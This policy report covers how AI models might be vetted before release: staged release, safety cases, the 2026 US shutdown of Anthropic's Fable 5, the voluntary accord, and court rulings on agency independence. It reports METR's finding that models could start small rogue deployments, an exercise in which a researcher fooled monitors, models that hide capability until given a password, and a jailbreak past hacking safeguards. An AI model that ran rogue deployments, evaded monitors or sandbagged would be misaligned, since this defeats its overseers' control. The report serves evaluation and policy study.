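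Harder tests would help, but they are getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* discusses the cost of adding 50 tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people do each task, for comparison with the model, would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A model released a few months later might complete nearly all of them, so new tasks would be needed.

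From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR carried out the most ambitious outside evaluation so far, assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The evaluation was not tied to a release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and much confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

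According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI models could plausibly start a small rogue operation inside a company but couldn't make it highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. The evidence included an exercise in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, would have caught the plan almost immediately.

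This finding is much more useful than a time horizon of between 11 and 270 hours. METR attributes it to the breadth of the work and the depth of its access, and now thinks that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising for this kind of risk than tests of a single model at release. That is a reason to have resident evaluators like those at large banks. But the finding will date quickly, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

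Access still depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove confidential details from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It made these arrangements partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. An agency with a legal right of access wouldn't have to offer those terms.

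### Releasing a model in stages

Drug trials start with a few dozen people and grow only if the results are good. Developers can release a model in a similar way. Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its launch, and OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is the best-known example.

The arithmetic of rare failures shows why this helps. Suppose a model gets through N uses without a failure, so that the failure rate is probably below 3/N. If the next stage allows ten times as many uses, the expected number of failures is at most

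(3/N) × 10N = 30

The limit is 30 for any N. A developer that starts with 3,000 clean tests and expands tenfold each time would reach 3 million uses in three steps. If all of those were clean too, the limit would be about one failure in a million uses, which would otherwise have taken 3 million laboratory tests to establish. If a stage produced failures, the developer could stop and repair the model before releasing it to many more people.

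Staged release works well for harms that are small, frequent and easy to notice, but not for a harm so large that the first instance is a catastrophe. Attackers may also wait until the model is widely available, or behave well during the preview to keep their access. The comparison with patients is also imperfect, because people in a drug trial agree to take the risk, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have heard of the model.

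Each stage also needs monitoring. If monitors notice only one failure in ten, a million uses without a reported failure provide about as much evidence of safety as 100,000 fully monitored ones. An agency should therefore test the monitors, for example by secretly sending the developer's service some dangerous requests and counting how many the monitors detect. GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards begin with a quick program that picks out conversations about cybersecurity and sends them to a second program, which blocks the most dangerous replies. Risky accounts may get further review, sometimes by a person.

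Monitoring after release can catch problems that earlier tests missed, since users try far more things than any test team. OpenAI reported that its automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip. It planned to continue the searches after release, and to reproduce each new jailbreak, fix it and test again. Drug companies also collect reports of side effects after approval, but they can't repair a molecule the way a developer can repair a model on its own servers.

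Even with a staged release, officials need enough evidence to allow the first stage and a rule for moving to the next one. The FDA has had trouble getting companies to finish follow-up studies, which suggests that permission for each stage should lapse automatically unless the developer submits the required data.

### An argument that a reviewer can attack

To show why a model is safe, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument from the evidence to the claim that a particular release is acceptable. Test scores alone don't provide this reasoning. Makers of submarines, railways and aircraft already use safety cases.

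To argue that a model is safe enough despite concerns about biological weapons, a developer could claim either that the model doesn't know enough to help make them or that, even if it does, safeguards would stop dangerous users from getting that help. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so its case depends on the safeguards, which need their own tests. UK AISI tests both what models know and how well their safeguards work, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains.

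OpenAI reports that in tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, experts who kept trying could get the model itself to give answers it shouldn't. But a separate program that checks conversations identified the most serious attacks, and the final system blocked them. Testing the model alone would have made the product look less safe than it was, but using ordinary users as testers would have overstated its safety, because few of them would have tried as hard as the experts.

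A reviewer should look for attacks that defeat several safeguards together. Suppose the model refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests and a filter, tested on its own, blocks 95 per cent. If the two fail independently, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. But if the same wording gets past both, nearly all requests that use it will succeed.

Anthropic has tried something like a safety case. It wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and gave METR an unredacted copy to review. METR (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, and published detailed criticism of it. Unlike a single score, the published review shows readers which parts of the argument an outsider accepted.

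A long argument can look stronger than it is. *Certified Safe* describes a proposal to give each claim in a safety case a probability and combine them. If an argument needs 20 independent claims and each is 99.7 per cent likely to be true, the argument is only about 94 per cent likely to hold. The individual probabilities are largely judgement, so the calculation is most useful for finding the weakest claim. The developer has a strong incentive to write persuasively, so the agency should pay someone to argue the other side.

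### What counts as a benefit?

The FDA can compare a leukaemia drug's side effects with the extra years it gives patients, but a general-purpose model might help students, cancer researchers and fraudsters alike. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, but adding up the value of everything people might do with a model is close to hopeless.

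The agency could reduce the problem by comparing the new model with those already on sale. Most users of a new model would otherwise use last year's, so the benefit of approving it is only its improvement over the older one. Likewise, if people can already get equally good help with an attack elsewhere, refusing the new model prevents less harm.

It also matters what happens after a refusal. Suppose a new model would bring its users $12 billion a year more than the existing one, and would do $12 billion of harm if it turned out to be unsafe. If refusal kept it off the market for a year, the benefit at stake would equal the harm, and the approval rule would require only a 50 per cent chance of safety. But if three more months of testing would reveal and fix any fault, waiting would cost only $3 billion. The bar would then be

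12 / (12 + 3) = 80 per cent

An agency can reasonably ask for more certainty when a short delay would provide it. Its case for delay is weaker if officials have no idea what they would learn.

Officials could also approve a model for some users before others. Network defenders gain a lot from a model that finds security flaws, and a developer can check who they are. OpenAI limits some of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities to verified defenders. Approving a model for defenders first may secure much of the benefit while giving attackers little, though one careless or dishonest defender could still help attackers.

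For the worst harms, it would be simpler to ignore benefits. The FAA requires a new plane to be safe and leaves airlines to decide whether it is useful enough to buy. An AI agency could likewise set a fixed maximum for catastrophic risk and weigh benefits only for models below it.

### How could approval be made workable?

*Certified Safe* gives the most detailed answer. It proposes that the agency and the developer agree, while the model is still in training, on a list of everything the developer must show before release. The FAA calls such a list a certification basis. Some of the FAA's entries are very specific, such as a rule that emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and it wrote 32 of them for the Airbus A380.

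Each item on an AI model's list would need a test with high sensitivity and specificity, meaning that safe models nearly always pass and unsafe ones nearly always fail. This would rule out the weak test above, which half of the unsafe models pass. For requirements too broad for one test, the developer would write a safety case. The developer would run the tests after training and submit each result as it came in, so that officials could start checking before all the tests were done.

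The developer would run most of the tests, and officials would repeat a sample of them. The author suggests keeping the sample secret and building a private collection of tests, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. Officials would have full access to the model, including its weights. They would also need proof that it was the same model the developer planned to sell, because researchers have shown that a model can act less capable than it is until someone enters a password.

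If a model failed a requirement, the developer could change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model would mean repeating a large share of the tests, so many developers would probably choose the narrower release. The final approval would state where and how the developer could offer the model, and would require further tests as people found new ways to increase its capabilities.

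All this would give the agency a much better record than a few weeks of red-teaming. Officials would also have to say in advance what they wanted, which would help honest developers plan. But the proposal depends on good tests for each item, and its author puts better evaluation methods among the most urgent priorities. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties from certain hazards. *Certified Safe* doesn't expect such a precise limit for AI soon. As an alternative, it mentions requiring developers to reduce a risk as far as reasonably practicable, provided the risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level.

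The author thinks the hardest part would be making the list of requirements complete. The FAA has decades of crashes to learn from and still keeps adding special conditions. A model could meet every requirement and still be dangerous, either in a way nobody had listed or because two features that were harmless separately were dangerous together. A statute should therefore let the agency refuse a model that has passed every test, if a named official gives specific written reasons that the developer can challenge in court. This would make approval less predictable for developers, but without that power, officials who discovered a new danger late in a review would have to approve the model anyway.

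## What happened when the White House vetted models without an agency?

In the summer of 2026, US officials used an export law to take Anthropic's newest models off the market, and delayed the launch of OpenAI's by asking the company to wait. The US had no AI regulator, no licensing law and no published standard that a model had to meet.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to find and fix software flaws. No official had told the company to limit access. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

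President Trump's order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it. In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in training was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and help officials choose those partners.

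Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but the section doesn't ban such requirements. The order also leaves intact any authority that other laws give to government departments, so officials could still stop a model if they found a suitable law. It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under the order if a 30-day review ran to 60 days.

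### Ninety minutes' notice

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Officials in the United States and Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

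At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

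This type of letter lets Commerce tell a single company, privately and without public rulemaking, that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but had never used one this broadly.

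It isn't clear that the law allowed it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. A more basic doubt is whether someone who sends a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. The user never gets the weights, and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on the answers, which Anthropic itself has warned about.

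The Harvard Law Review essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds it plausible, partly because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law was enough.

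No court settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes tools for lawyers and has Canadian developers, sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained an extra filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again the next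 day.

Sacks said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tried could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the ban prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could repeat them, and its account is much more specific than the administration's public case.

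Sacks's account does contain one good argument for the order. If Anthropic really had refused to change anything when officials asked, the order achieved what their requests had not, since they got a fix 18 days after issuing it.

### A request to OpenAI

On 25 June news broke that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman the day before and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

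OpenAI started a limited preview on 26 June. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives said they couldn't share how the White House was making its choices. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The model became public on 9 July.

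When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' July *Scoop* (2026), adding that the companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was legally right, since OpenAI could have refused the request. But the request came within two weeks of Commerce shutting down the models of a competitor, Anthropic, which had reportedly turned down a similar one. OpenAI probably didn't agree only out of fear, because it had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown.

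| | Mythos, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June and July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| Legal power | None needed | Export control law | None |
| Government's published standard | None | None | None |
| Time | About two months, until Fable 5 came out | 18 days | 13 days |
| Appeal | Not applicable | A lawsuit, or private negotiation | None, because officially there was no decision |

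### A framework kept private

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and presented it to companies three days later, but didn't publish it. Attendees couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", according to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026). The exact threshold is classified. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A White House official answered that not being classified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

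Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a foreign government could learn what American testers look for. But officials could have published the rules on how long a review may last, who makes the final decision and how a company can object. Those rules would not help hackers or reveal the tests.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by their unreleased models. Axios calls this a significant gap after a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

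### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon, whose researchers had found the flaw in Fable 5, didn't sign it.

The accord lists four voluntary steps, including internal controls, an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. It adds that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing".

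These steps concern how a company runs itself, while the summer's interventions each concerned a particular model. That makes the accord more like bank supervision than drug approval, except that no supervisor can order a company to fix problems.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The name matches Trump's instruction that government agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). By the middle of the month the force had started work with a 120-day time limit. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts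 work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

The accord had no dates. The force agreed some with the six companies, and the White House published them on 3 December.

| By the end of | Each company has promised to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and announce what technical controls it will adopt and when |
| January 2027 | Bring in basic internal standards for the controls and try to convene an independent committee of the board to check on progress |

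Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that all of this is still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor in December, receive a damning report in June and release its next model anyway. The companies also set their own minimum standards.

The accord is faster than legislation, though. If the companies keep their promises, all six will have auditors about three months after signing. Most of the SAFE Act would take far longer to come into force, even if Congress passed it immediately, so there may be no alternative to these promises for the next year or so.

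### A licence in all but name?

The Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval but argues that the White House created something worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within limits set by Congress. A formal system would also have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Companies got none of these protections over the summer, and Cato expects retaliation against any company that refuses the "pseudo-voluntary" tests.

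Cato has a strong case on Fable 5. It found no report of an expert evaluation behind the order, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. The comparison with the FDA is less fair on speed, since both companies had their models on general sale within three weeks, far sooner than a drug review would have allowed. Cato also makes the FDA sound more reliable than Cato itself believes, since the same article warns that the FDA could impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. But a drug company in that position would at least have a formal decision to challenge.

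The companies objected too, calling the government's moves excessive for the safety problems it had identified, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Companies prefer rules they can plan around and would like to help write them. The plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, which the Treasury Secretary helped develop, was partly a response to these complaints.

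The administration's defence is that it worked with the companies and avoided a slow bureaucracy. This has some merit. Both companies had talked to officials before their launches, and Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for research. Some of that cooperation came after a ban, so it's hard to say how much was voluntary. Support for vetting was also shaky inside Trump's circle. In July, after a Chinese company released a strong new model, Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, though he had defended the action against Anthropic only a month earlier.

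Safety groups think the government has demanded too little. In their September letter, sent two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They and Cato both want Congress to write the rules, but Cato would limit any law to significant risks and put tight checks on the regulator.

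Some people suspect politics explains the treatment of Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The request to OpenAI weakens this theory a little, because it shows officials were worried about other companies' models too. But OpenAI got a request and a 13-day preview, while Anthropic got an order and 90 minutes. Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the difference reflects the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's reported refusal to act, or the fact that Fable 5 was already on sale.

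### Would written rules have helped?

Published criteria would have helped most. Anthropic is drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily somebody could obtain the technique.

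On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the other two, since it was essentially a request for the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and Anthropic had described it publicly in its statement. Someone would still have to decide how to combine the four scores, and it shouldn't be the developers. But Anthropic and the government would at least have been arguing about the same questions, and a third party could have checked the answers.

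How the ban ended shows the same need. Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. No published rule sets out whether 95 per cent would have been enough, so Google and OpenAI can't tell from this case what to aim for.

An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes that restrictions lapse unless the government produces an independently checked finding and a written decision by a deadline. The deadline itself might have made little difference. If it had been 14 days, the order against Anthropic would have expired on 26 June, only four days before officials withdrew it. The benefit would have come mainly from the written decision. American officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, but the government reversed course three days after the launch. Written reasons would have shown whether Amazon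 had found something new or officials had changed their minds about a known risk. The government could have kept the technical details in a classified annex.

It's harder to know whether a statutory agency would have made better decisions. Nobody knows what attacks might have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online, so the ban could have been a damaging mistake or a sensible precaution. An agency with good procedures might also have taken three months over GPT-5.6. The summer's events are much better evidence of how officials treated the companies than of whether they were right to worry.

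Appeals would need a new arrangement because ordinary courts are too slow. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain decision, the federal appeals court in Washington agreed to expedite the case and heard arguments on 19 May, but didn't rule until 25 September, when it rejected the company's petitions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge can sometimes suspend an order sooner. But earlier in the same case, the court said it wouldn't lightly override the department's security judgments during a military conflict, and judges might be just as reluctant to second-guess officials about a jailbreak. A developer would probably do better with a small panel of technical experts inside the agency, separate from the staff who issued the order and required to rule within a week.

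## Can an AI regulator be protected from political pressure?

If an appeals panel inside the agency ruled against the White House, the president could try to replace its members or the agency's head. Legislators can make that harder with several kinds of protection. The Federal Reserve Board has most of them, while the FDA has few.

| Device | What it does | Federal Reserve Board | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
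| Fixed term | Lets officials stay on under a new president | 14 years | None |
| Staggered terms | Stop one president from filling every seat at once | Yes | Only one commissioner |
| Removal protection | Requires a stated cause for dismissal | Yes | No |
| Several members | Stop one person from changing policy alone | Seven | No |
| Party limit | Reserves some seats for people outside the president's party | No | No |
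| Own rule-making power | Stops a cabinet secretary from rewriting the rules | Yes | No, the power legally belongs to the health secretary |
| Published reasons | Let outsiders compare a decision with the evidence | Minutes and votes on interest rates | Staff reviews of approved drugs |
| Court review | Lets a judge cancel an unlawful or unsupported decision | For orders against banks, but hardly ever for interest rates | Yes |

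The Fed's seven governors serve 14-year terms, long enough to outlast most presidents, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). One seat comes up every two years, so a president who served eight years would fill four of the seven, unless some governors resigned early.

At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, no more than three of the five commissioners can come from one party, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Fed has no such limit. Commissioners from the minority party usually lose the important votes, but they can publish a dissent, which makes it harder to hide White House pressure on the agency.

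Fixed terms and limits on how many members can come from one party achieve little if the president can dismiss members at will. A president with that power over the Fed could replace all seven governors in his first month, however many years they had left in their terms.

### What protected the FDA?

Custom was the FDA's main protection from political pressure. Agency scientists and their immediate supervisors nearly always made the approval decisions, according to Newsday. Political appointees stayed out partly to avoid the appearance of interference, according to RAPS's *FDA staff raise alarm over CNPV*. This custom also helped drug companies, which could plan a long series of trials only if the agency would still accept the design years later.

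The courts also helped, though slowly. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and ordered the government to lift the age limit.

The custom broke down within about a year of President Trump's return to office. Nearly all of the FDA's senior career officials resigned, retired or lost their jobs in that time, according to Perrone (2026) in *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year*. Six people ran the drug centre in one year.

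In June 2025 the FDA launched a voucher programme that promises some companies a decision on a drug in one to two months instead of the usual six to ten. Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) quotes the agency's description of these companies as "supporting U.S. national interests". A committee of senior officials votes on whether to approve a voucher drug, a decision reviewers used to make. Critics complain that political appointees choose the drugs using opaque criteria, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

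Ten of the first 22 drugs given vouchers came from companies that had made price deals with the White House, according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group. That is weak evidence of favouritism, since a big drug company is more likely than a small one to have both a price deal and a promising drug. The timing is more suspicious. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, from PBS, reports that when Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both in time for Trump's news conference. In April 2026 Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three.

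Political appointees also blocked products. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) reports that an acting head of the FDA's drug centre repeatedly overruled career scientists to stop an approval of Tzield, a diabetes drug, without documenting any evidence for doing so. The public knows this because the next acting head wrote a memo about it. In February 2026 the agency's vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, refused to consider Moderna's new flu vaccine. The FDA reversed that decision after Moderna promised a formal challenge and asked the White House to intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether legal procedure or lobbying caused the reversal.

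Lobbyists say companies' plans for dealing with the FDA used to be largely technical but now include a strategy for approaching the White House, according to a press report republished by Rep. Auchincloss's office (2026).

The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026. Vaping executives had told Trump that Makary was blocking their products, and anti-abortion groups had accused him of delaying a review of the abortion pill. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. decided to remove him and the White House then agreed. Makary's acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, is close to the administration but has promised to minimise political interference and listen to career scientists, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026).

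The Senate still has some influence. In November the White House dropped Heidi Overton, its nominee for FDA commissioner, because she lacked support in Congress (Lindsey 2026, *White House drops Heidi Overton's FDA nomination*). But an acting commissioner whom the Senate never confirmed can run the agency while senators hold out for a better nominee.

The pressure has made the FDA less predictable, with quick reviews for some companies and unexpected rejections for others. None of this proves that the agency has approved a dangerous drug for political reasons, and the health department says career scientists agreed on the approval of a Lilly injector. An AI agency would be more exposed to political pressure. It would have no old customs to restrain its political leaders, and it would regulate far fewer companies, whose chief executives can probably all get a meeting with the president.

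### Two rulings on one day

Congress could once have given an AI commission the same removal protection as the FTC. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt couldn't fire an FTC commissioner over policy. The justices reasoned that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so its members didn't have to answer to the president.

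In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter. He didn't accuse them of misconduct, but told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. In the majority opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone and so must be able to dismiss the people who help.

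Roberts said the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, when it investigates companies and judges cases against them, and when it sues in federal court. An AI regulator that set testing rules, ordered a company to withdraw a model and sued for fines would be doing all three. More generally, the majority treats any agency that carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties" as using executive power. That would cover every agency that could block a model.

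The same day, the court voted five to four to stop Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continues. He had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud from before she took office. The court found that he hadn't given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them, and that a social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" didn't meet those requirements.

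The majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) also made it harder to use minor misconduct as a pretext for firing a Fed governor. "Cause" must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The court didn't decide whether the allegation against Cook meets that threshold. Trump can try again to fire her after a hearing, and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that nobody yet knows whether he would succeed.

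The reason for treating the Fed differently is mainly historical. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and a later Congress chartered the Second in 1816. Both banks had considerable independence from the president. Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors to run the first bank because he feared that politicians would give in to "the temptations of momentary exigencies", much like the modern economic argument about inflation. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition and that the founders didn't want political interference in monetary policy.

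The Fed's exception looks fragile. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in that case, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). But only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional, and the government hadn't challenged it.

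### Could an AI agency use the Fed's exception?

An AI agency could make Hamilton's argument, since a president may well be tempted to release a risky model before an election. But the argument succeeded in *Cook* because Congress had acted on it in 1791. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask whether other agencies have a founding-era counterpart, and no one then licensed anything much like software.

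Copying the Fed's structure wouldn't do much to protect an AI regulator from political pressure. Congress could set up regional AI institutes owned by private companies and overseen by a board whose members serve 14-year terms. But the board would lack the Fed's history, and it would still be ordering private companies to do things.

Congress might instead give the job to the Fed. In a footnote to *Cook*, the court warned that its decision doesn't suggest Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Fed can check how a bank uses AI to approve loans because it already supervises the bank, but deciding whether OpenAI may release a model that is good at hacking has very little to do with monetary policy.

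People who want "a Fed for AI" mostly want to copy the Fed's bank supervisors. The Supreme Court upheld the Fed's existing enforcement powers, but its reasons were about monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that important questions remain about how much executive power the Fed can use while its governors are protected from removal without cause. An AI agency modelled on the bank supervisors would therefore be copying the part of the Fed with the weaker claim to independence.

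### The case for presidential control

Many people think the court was right, and their reasons apply strongly to AI. If officials can block a technology that affects jobs, medicine and war, voters should be able to remove whoever is responsible. Roberts argues that when a president controls the officials who use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

He also denies that independent agencies escape politics. Officials who don't depend on the president tend to pay more attention to Congress, which writes their statutes and can summon them to hearings. On this view, protecting an AI commission from the president would mostly transfer influence from the White House to a few committee chairs, whom most Americans can't vote for.

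Caruso (2026) goes further, saying in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC officials could make policy and punish people with "no meaningful check". She writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which brings lawsuits to limit government power. Her claim is exaggerated, because courts could overturn the FTC's decisions and Congress could change its powers. But an AI commission would have a less settled goal than the Fed. If voters elected a president who promised to speed up AI, five commissioners appointed by an earlier president could spend years slowing it down.

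The weakness of this argument is that voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues at once. Few would switch sides over one AI model, even if they knew the White House had intervened, and a president in a second term can't run again. In the summer of 2026, presidential control also didn't make it clear who was responsible. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, then denied the company needed its permission to release it.

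Tucker would let politicians overrule an agency only if they did so publicly. This would give voters the information Roberts's argument assumes they have, though a president might still prefer to pressure officials privately.

In September, Trump argued for presidential control by posting that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*.

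### What can Congress still do?

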